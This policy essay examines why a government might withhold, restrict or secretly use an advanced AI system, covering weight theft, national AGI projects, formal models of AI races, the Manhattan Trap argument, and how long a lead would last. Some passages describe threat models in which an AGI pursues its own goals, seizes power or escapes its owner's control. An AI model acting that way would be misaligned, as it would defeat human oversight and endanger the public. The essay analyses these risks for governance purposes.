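# Why a government might withhold or restrict a newly built advanced AI system: racing, secrecy, public distrust and nuclear rivals

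## The decision a government would face

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that acquires its abilities through training on large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and so far they have come from private companies. Several of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are openly trying to build systems that outdo humans at most cognitive tasks, as Barnett and Scher note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

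Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, though since 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI of every kind. A government might come to hold either kind of system by building it, taking over the company that built it, or directing that company through law and contract. It would then have to decide whether to announce the system, share it, restrict it, hide it or use it.

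### Weights, chips and copies

Training begins with a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's weights. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips run data through the model and adjust each weight slightly to improve the output. The result is a file of numbers. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. To use the model, someone must load the file onto suitable chips, which carry out the multiplications that turn a question into an answer. Having a finished system therefore means having both the weights and enough computing power to run them.

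Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so one model can be run as many times at once as the available chips allow, with each instance working on its own task. Gibbons writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, which are instances that pursue a goal through many steps on their own. If a government acquired a model as good as a competent engineer, it would have as many such engineers that same day as its data centres could run. Atomic bombs could not be multiplied this way, because each one needed its own uranium or plutonium.

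Thieves can copy the file too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that China is already taking weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He gives no evidence of a particular theft. If he's right, a government could be deciding whether to withhold a system that its main rival already runs.

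Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these "open-weight" models, run them on private machines and adapt them, and the developer can then neither count the copies nor recall them. A joint inquiry by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The best available figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026) explains in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that this may be a serious undercount, because a firm that runs a model on its own hardware does not appear in OpenRouter's billing records.

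Some time always passes between the end of training and any announcement. The developer tests the model, adds safeguards, and often uses it internally. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it released the model the following March. During this period, the developer can already use the model, but could also lose control of it or have it stolen. Hastings-Woodhouse cites this as a reason for reporting rules that begin well before release.

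Governments don't automatically learn of a system in that interval either. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, and to share the results of certain safety tests. It did not require them to run any particular test or to report that a particular ability had emerged, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

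### How a state could come to hold such a system

The most direct route is a national programme. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for one. Congress set up the Commission, an advisory body, in 2000 to report each year on the security side of trade with China. The Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). This was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. It would also give the executive authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and have the Pentagon give AI projects a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders a supplier must fill first.

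The Commission thus named its plan after a state laboratory, though the plan was largely to pay companies. It also defined AGI inconsistently, as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every domain that would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that met the second condition would be close to superintelligence. Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*, a newsletter essay on the report, said the passage was so unlike the surrounding prose that it read like an insertion. Two years later, the Commission's call had not produced a federal programme to build AGI.

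Most other countries would find this route even harder. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that middle powers, which have money and talent but lack the scale of the United States or China, have tried for years to get near the frontier and failed, and that even some firms close to it are struggling to stay there.

Merging or taking over existing companies would be quicker. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this in "The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the American security establishment would start taking AGI seriously and that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think this required legal nationalisation. The leading laboratories and cloud companies might join a common venture, more or less willingly, and work for the state much as aircraft makers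 work for the Pentagon. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. They later turned Aschenbrenner's forecast and similar writing by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, into a scenario they call the "US National Project", in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high.

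It is too early in late 2026 to call Aschenbrenner wrong, because the dates he gave have not yet arrived. The first part of his forecast has held up fairly well. The government did step in, most forcefully in June 2026, when it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The merger he predicted has not happened. The laboratories remain separate companies, and Gibbons complains in War on the Rocks that their chief executives still make the consequential decisions about release.

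Public ownership of AI has become an ordinary political topic. In June 2026 Adam Thierer attacked the idea in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees it as the latest example of an old pattern in which every major technology brings calls for central management in the name of safety or jobs. A month later Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, supports public ownership as a way to take the technology out of the hands of "oligarchs". These are polemics, and they show only that a takeover has advocates and opponents across the usual party lines.

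A state can also direct a company without taking ownership of it. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, an American law under which the president can compel firms to accept national defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Read literally, the Act might let a president claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model, which would be close to nationalisation. But lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts.

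There is some evidence that this kind of pressure has limits. When Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract over its objections to uses connected with autonomous weapons and surveillance, the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Gibbons reports that the courts found the action unlawful. A government that relies on contracts may therefore find that a supplier refuses its terms and that a court supports the refusal.

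### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and placed it under the Department of Energy. The order compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites that comparison as part of its evidence that the administration wants a race.

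The programme is more modest than the comparison suggests, since its goal is more productive research rather than AGI. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) quotes its stated aim of connecting supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and datasets to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

By July 2026, after several delays, the mission had a platform to demonstrate, but only in a pre-recorded video. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), 278 research teams would get access and use a "Model Access Gateway" to pick a frontier model, generate a key and start work. On the same day, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, partly as computing credits and access to AI models. The consortium then included all 17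 national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and foundations.

An access key lets a scientist query a model but doesn't by itself give the government the model's weights. The department owns some of the infrastructure for running models, and Argonne National Laboratory was developing a service to run them, as Department of Energy (2026) slides from March show. Genesis therefore supplies scientists, data and supercomputers but depends on partners for its frontier models.

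The funding comparison supports the same conclusion. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the yearly cost of the Manhattan Project at about 0.4 per cent of national output, or roughly $100 billion at today's scale. The first Genesis grant round came to $293 million. Adding the partners' $800 million brings the total to about one per cent of that yearly cost, not counting the national laboratories' own budgets.

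### Who knows, and who may use it

However a government acquires a system, its choices differ in who knows the system exists and who may use it. Writers on the subject mostly discuss five options.

| Option | Who knows it exists | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Everyone | Anyone with enough computing power to run the published weights |
| Staged release | Everyone | Chosen users first, the public later |
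| Restricted access | Usually everyone | Only chosen users, countries or purposes, with no promise of more |
| Secret holding | The state or project | Nobody, apart from the project's own testers |
| Secret use | The state or project | The state's own agencies |

Companies have already tried the open options in this table. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K2.5 model, and the American company that makes the Cursor coding tool built its own model on top of them. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group of trusted organisations so they could fix weaknesses in their software before others learned to exploit them.

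Withholding a system means giving nobody outside the state or project access to it, which does not require secrecy. When OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model in 2026, the public knew about the model but could not use it. A government could also keep a system's abilities secret while allowing some access to it. If it let a company sell a weakened version and kept the full one to itself, millions of people would use the system without knowing what it can really do.

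Restriction and secrecy serve different purposes. A government restricts a system because of what some users might do with it, or because it wants an advantage that others lack. It can do this publicly, and publicity may even help, since allies who know about the system have a reason to bargain for access. Secrecy guards against reactions to the news that the system exists, which restricting access would not prevent. A rival that has never used the system may still speed up its own work or try to steal or sabotage the system, and a legislature may cut off funding.

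Secrecy also has more drawbacks than restriction. Restricting a system means losing sales and the chance for a large number of users to find its flaws. Keeping it secret means losing both of those, and in addition a hidden capability can't deter anyone, outside experts can't check it, and every engineer who worked on it has to keep quiet.

### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

The Manhattan Project comes up in nearly every discussion of this choice, and the comparison fits in some respects. Fear of Germany drove that project, as fear of China drives the proposals of the 2020s. The earlier fear was mistaken, because Germany had decided against a sprint for the bomb by June 1942 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Gibbons sees another similarity in how power is concentrated. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model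 that may eventually harm millions. She adds that the president answers to voters and can be impeached, while the executives answer to investors.

AI differs from the atomic bomb first in who builds it. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government initiated and oversaw the whole atomic project and understood its science. With AI, the government starts as an outsider. It has to obtain a system before it can withhold one, and the people who understand that system work for someone else.

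A second difference is commercial demand. Nuclear planners use the term "surety" to mean that weapons stay safe, secure and under positive control. Gibbons argues that the AI business depends on rapid and wide distribution, so the developer's need for income conflicts with this kind of control. The atomic bomb had no commercial customers in 1945, but a state that withholds a frontier model today takes a product away from its developer, and someone has to bear the financial loss.

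Chessen, a former AI strategist at the State Department, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, also object to the Manhattan Project model because of its purpose. The project had a single intended use, but they expect AGI to be useful almost everywhere, so the country that applies it best would gain more than the country that invents it. They would copy the Apollo moon programme, which was public and civilian. They also think that attempts to lock up AGI knowledge will probably fail. This is persuasive about ideas, which researchers publish and carry from job to job. It is less persuasive about a particular file of weights, which a careful holder might guard temporarily, and a government may not need to guard it for longer.

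Several frontier developers, in more than one country, also have models of similar capability, and the House inquiry describes Chinese open-weight models as near-frontier. If the American government withheld one company's model, competing models would stay on the market. The government's gain would depend on how much more valuable the best system is than the next best, and the sources disagree about that. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value is a matter of degree, whereas even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms its owner's position. On that view, withholding a model would give the government a modest advantage that shrinks as others catch up.

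Leicht considers the opposite possibility, that the leading systems confer a decisive economic and military advantage, and thinks the evidence increasingly supports it. Commerce so far looks more like the continuous picture. The three American companies in the House inquiry chose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and found Chinese models competitive on all four. That is weak evidence about war or espionage, where a small difference in the ability to break into a network could matter much more than it does in a food-delivery app.

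## Racing: how a close rival reduces caution

A government with a new system and no serious rival can test it for another six months and lose little besides six months of use. If a rival is three months behind, the government would lose its lead by running the same tests, so it may well cut them short. Several frontier developers are close together, so a government today would probably have such a rival.

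*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this worry into a short mathematical model. The model is still the usual starting point for formal work on AI races.

### The model

Some number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

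A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the safe AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. So if μ is 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them. If μ is 10, skipping precautions hardly helps.

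Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. This could happen because a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. The teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

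Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. It gains in the cases where it would otherwise have lost by less than ε, which have a probability of ε/μ. In those cases it swaps a rival's victory, worth s(1 − e), for its own, worth s. The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost falls on the cases where it would have won anyway, because its AI is now slightly more likely to fail. That cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost cancel:

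se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(ne)

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams choose 1 whenever the formula gives more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team in a two-team race chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. Extra rivals make disaster more likely because each team becomes less likely to win by playing safe, and so has less to lose by taking risks.

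### Why knowing the rival's position can be dangerous

Now suppose that two teams know both capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking the other team into overtaking. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so victory would be worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as

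s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, again capped at 1. If e = 1 and the gap is 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and disaster is 90 per cent likely. If the gap is 0.8, disaster is 20 per cent likely. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 are on average one third apart, so with μ = e = 1 the leader's safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is two thirds. The paper's general formula for this case, 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), gives the same figure.

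Two teams that know each other's strength run a greater risk than two that have no information, 67 per cent against 50. Teams without information choose one level of caution for every race they might be in, while informed teams adjust to the race they are in, and close races are more common than lopsided ones. With these numbers, the gap in strength is less than a half in three races out of four, and in all of those the informed leader takes fewer precautions than an uninformed one would.

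There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Take two teams, one of which has capability x. It would win anyway only if its rival were weaker, which has probability x/μ. A weak team therefore has little to lose by cutting corners, while its chance of jumping past a slightly stronger rival is as good as anyone's. Balancing gain against cost for any number of teams gives

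s = x/(en − e + 1)

with the usual ceiling. For two teams at full enmity, that is half the team's own capability. The stronger team wins, and the stronger of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third. The chance of disaster is again two thirds.

The formulas give different rankings for other values:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
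|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

*Chance of disaster, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues*

Total ignorance is the safest state in every row, but no government can choose it, because it will know something about its own programme. The practical comparison is between the last two columns, where the effect of openness depends on enmity and on how much ability counts. Nobody has measured e or μ for a real contest, so the percentages show only whether the risk rises or falls.

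### What later models change

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its two states also trade safety against speed, but a lead only raises the probability of winning. The size of that increase depends on a number m, called decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 99 per cent of the time if m is 50.

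When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are nearly level and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually larger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. They expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Today's frontier models seem to fit that description, since each generation builds on the last, so the original warning against public knowledge may still apply to them, though this is a guess about their decisiveness and not a measurement.

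Better information would have eased the race to build the atomic bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say that he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. The project continued partly because Germany's progress was uncertain. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

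The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. This is reasonable if a single machine settles everything on the day it is finished, but less so if several developers have similar systems, any of which might escape control or help someone build a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, and find that the more they matter, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take too few.

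Another simplification is that safety work only slows a team down, so no team learns from a near miss and no test result makes the next system both safer and better. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the same assumption in politics, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He replies that companies report faster development under well-designed rules, and that clear rules attract investment. But much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, so it is little help in estimating what would be lost by keeping a finished frontier model off the market for six months. Some precautions probably do bring benefits that make up for the time they take, but that is harder to argue for a long delay when a rival is close behind.

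A wide gap may not be safe either. In the 2013 model, a big lead always makes the leader more careful. But in a model by Stafford and others that follows the race over time, as described by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technology before they have learned to make it safe. In that model, a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up, but one that hates or fears the leader enough has less reason to wait.

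### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

For a government, the most important assumption in the 2013 model is that a disaster is never worse than total defeat. At e = 1 the two are equally bad, so a team facing defeat has nothing to lose by gambling. This assumption looks wrong if the disaster could be human extinction.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, and a winner that paused never does. A safe win is worth 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which has no upper limit.

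Their formulas give two thresholds for C when two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1 in their notation). If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the loser instead keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, perhaps because the winner's discoveries spread, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so less fear is enough to stop the race.

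The outcome can differ when one state is ahead. If its lead is 0.2 on the model's capability scale and the loser again gets nothing, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses whatever happens while the laggard sprints to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". In that case, a government with the best system cannot rely on its own restraint to set an example for its rival.

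These numbers depend on the 15 per cent risk assigned to racing, which comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. If the risk were 5 per cent, the lower threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. A "pause" in the model always ends with somebody building a safe superintelligence, so the results have little bearing on a permanent ban.

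RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a compatible conclusion with a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline programme and a faster, riskier one, and exactly one of them is assumed to build AGI. If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both tend to hurry. If the risk is greater, they may still hurry, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared risks that accumulate during development can also create conditions for cooperation. In these models, a state's caution depends on how it compares catastrophe with defeat, but the models can't establish which is worse.

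### The case for racing

Some people think the answer is clear and that their country should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out that view as four premises:

1. AGI, or something about as powerful, is technically feasible soon.
2. A state that controls it while its rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough to impose its will on all of them.
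3. A state's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

A state should therefore avoid anything that slows its own development and try to slow its rivals. The argument is about national self-interest, so it would apply to China as much as to the United States.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they present the case for it fairly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast a government AGI project, writes that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Some evidence also supports the last premise. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence the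 following month, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plan and argued that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage.

Defenders of racing can add that if AGI would cure diseases and raise incomes, each year of delay harms people it could have helped. They can also argue that safety research needs frontier models, both to study and to use as researchers, so slowing frontier development would slow safety work too. And if AI systems begin to improve AI research, progress may become so fast that a small lead turns into a large one.

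Their best argument, I think many readers will feel, is the 2013 model itself.

In that model, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and hardly any when its rival is level with it. A state could therefore build a lead by moving fast early and then use that lead to take precautions, whereas moving slowly leaves it level with its rival.

### The objections

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by listing the dangers of AGI. An AGI might pursue its own goals and seize power. Even an obedient one could serve a tyrant or provoke a rival into a preventive war. It could also cause one disruption after another until institutions fail, or gradually take over decisions that people used to make. Technical safety research directly addresses only disobedient AI. A race leaves little time or openness for the laws, treaties and public debate needed to address the other dangers.

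They also argue that safety research is a reason not to race. Much of that research consists of tests that show when a system has become dangerous, and such tests are useful only if the developer can stop after a bad result. A state that is racing has made it very hard to stop. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

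Finally, they doubt that a slight lead would bring decisive superiority, which makes winning the race less valuable. They represent these steps in a simple payoff table, in which only the order of the numbers matters. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a similar table with different values in *The Manhattan Trap*.

| What happens | The case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize | Katzke and Futerman |
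|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Payoff to one state*

The case for racing rests on a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or races too (2 instead of 0). Yet both would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3, to a mutual race, which gives each of them 2. Taking the dangers of AI into account makes the race worse for both states but doesn't change either one's incentive to join it.

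A state that doubts the prize for winning still has a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is strictly correct, because a state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back. But if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so any doubt that the rival will hold back favours racing. Their conclusion therefore needs more support, and they argue that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

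Whether a rival is racing is an empirical question. One argument made in 2025 was that no race between states was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. If so, a state that began to race might cause the contest it feared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) still judges that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It also quotes President Trump's slogan from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which a Chinese planner could reasonably take as evidence that the United States is racing. Alibaba's roadmap could likewise persuade Washington that China is racing, although a company's plan is weaker evidence than a state programme.

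A government could also avoid choosing between racing and slowing everyone down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States focus on avoiding disaster and being able to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however fast the technology moves. This would make losing less damaging, which is one of the things that makes states more careful in the models above.

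### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' main premises: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that racing defeats its own purpose if these premises are true.

Under those assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might go to war to stop it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways war might be avoided. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to either. The project might stay secret, which they think unlikely given the energy, chips and people it would use. Or the rival might not attack because it expects to win the race, but that requires a very close race, which would use up the spare time that was supposed to make racing safe.

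A good reply to the argument from the 2013 model is that a large lead, though it lets the leader be careful, also gives the laggard its strongest reason to attack. This danger is smaller if the laggard is unsure how far behind it is, or judges an attack too dangerous whatever the gap. Nuclear-armed states have tolerated a great deal from one another because they judged an attack too dangerous.

A state that avoided war would still have to control what it built. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of a great power could also overwhelm those of its owner. Katzke and Futerman add that only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, since rivals could keep up with anything slower, and that rapid progress leaves the least time to develop methods of control. If control succeeded, a handful of officials or executives would command a force that no court or legislature could resist,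 so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end it in the United States.

They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. With the payoffs in the last column of the table, holding back is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is this low because they give mutual restraint a payoff of 10. If that payoff were only 3, a state would need to think the chance was more than one in two, and if it were less than 2, the situation would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

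Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational government that fears superintelligence might still build it. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, even if it sincerely fears losing control, because 10 is less than 20. If inspections or good intelligence lowered its estimate for China below 10 per cent, it would stop.

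## A temporary lead and the temptation to use it

A government that obtains a powerful system before its rivals has to decide what to do while they lack it. The most it could gain is a decisive strategic advantage, on which the case for racing depends. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who also worked on the 2013 race model, defined this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable the leading project to "achieve complete world domination". A state that would win most of its wars doesn't meet this standard if some rival could still inflict enough damage to deter it from attacking.

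An AI lead gives its holder this kind of advantage only if the lead lasts long enough to use, the system's abilities turn into military or political power, and rivals can't respond in time. A state can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, long enough to use that lead, but it still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

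Bostrom thought that whether one project could get far ahead of its rivals depended mostly on how quickly AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, a rival even a few weeks behind would have no chance to react. If that took decades, several projects would probably get there at about the same time. If it took between some months and a few years, he thought either outcome was possible.

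### How far ahead the leaders are

By public measurements, the leading developers are months ahead of their competitors. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared models using scores from a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. The best American model scored 9.26 per cent higher than the best Chinese model in January 2024, and 1.70 per cent higher in February 2025. In January 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023.

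Open-weight models are also close behind. Epoch put their average lag at about three months in October 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave a range of four to eight months that December. The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests, and the lag changes with every major release.

All of these figures compare published models, so a state that withheld its best system would be further ahead than any public chart showed. Withholding might also slow its competitors, because developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers only if they can query the stronger one. But a rival state may have an unpublished system too.

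A government with a lead would have trouble knowing how long that lead was. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count aircraft or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are often wrong. Barnett and Scher list how to measure an American lead as an open research question.

### What six months of private use could do

A common measure of a model's capability is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months, and the state's new model can do 20-hour tasks while its rival's best model can do 10-hour tasks. The state is then four months ahead.

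Now suppose that the state withholds the model and uses it for AI research, and that this doubles the state's pace. In six months it makes a year's worth of ordinary progress, which is three doublings, and reaches 160-hour tasks. The rival continues at the old pace and reaches about 28-hour tasks. The state's lead has grown from four months of ordinary progress to ten, and its model can do tasks nearly six times as long as the rival's can.

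But the rival may speed up too. After four months it has a 20-hour model, as good as the one that doubled the state's speed. If it has enough chips and uses the model in the same way, its speed also doubles. By the sixth month it can do 40-hour tasks, and at its new speed it needs only four more months to reach 160 hours, so the state's lead in time is back to four months.

This result also holds for more dramatic accelerations. If two states follow the same path and one starts four months later, it stays four months behind however steep the path becomes, but the difference in capability between them grows as the path steepens.

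| What the rival does | State's model after six months | Rival's model | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at the old pace | 160 hours | 28 hours | 10 months |
| Doubles its pace once it has a 20-hour model | 160 hours | 40 hours | 4 months |
| Doubles its pace from the start | 160 hours | 80 hours | 2 months |
| Steals the newest weights in month six | 160 hours | 160 hours | None |

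*A worked example with assumed numbers*

Theft does the most damage because the thief gets all the progress in one file. The thief would still need enough chips and would lack the training data and know-how behind the model, though a system that good could help the thief's researchers work them out. A state that keeps a model to itself for six months therefore gives others more reason to steal the file each month.

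The assumption that research speed doubles also needs support. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents, which already do much of the engineering at AI companies, may be the start of a cycle in which AI builds better AI. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who expect a century of technological progress in a decade if development continues without an agreement to slow down. The sceptics they cite answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

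AI research faces a similar obstacle. An agent may write an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run on chips, sometimes for weeks. If half of a project's time goes on thinking and coding and half on waiting for results, a model that did all the thinking and coding instantly would only double the project's pace. To speed it up further, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments or the computing each one needs. Research would be self-sustaining if each improvement sped up the search for the next one enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. AI now writes a large share of code, but that share doesn't measure how fast research is progressing, so it can't show whether this is happening.

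### From capability to power

A model that can do 160-hour tasks is not yet a weapon, but *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes two ways it could become a source of power. Testifying before a Senate subcommittee, Mitre, who directs research on global risks at RAND, asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model equal to a million programmers, all as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones. Such a system might find so many flaws in an enemy's networks that its owner could disable them in one "splendid first cyber strike", which would give an advantage to whoever moved first.

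Mitre's other possibility was a gradual change in what armies are good at, for instance if AI made it easier to find forces than to hide them. This kind of advantage goes to the military that adopts AI most widely and skilfully. Its rivals have time to adopt AI too, and a few months' head start on the underlying model may matter little.

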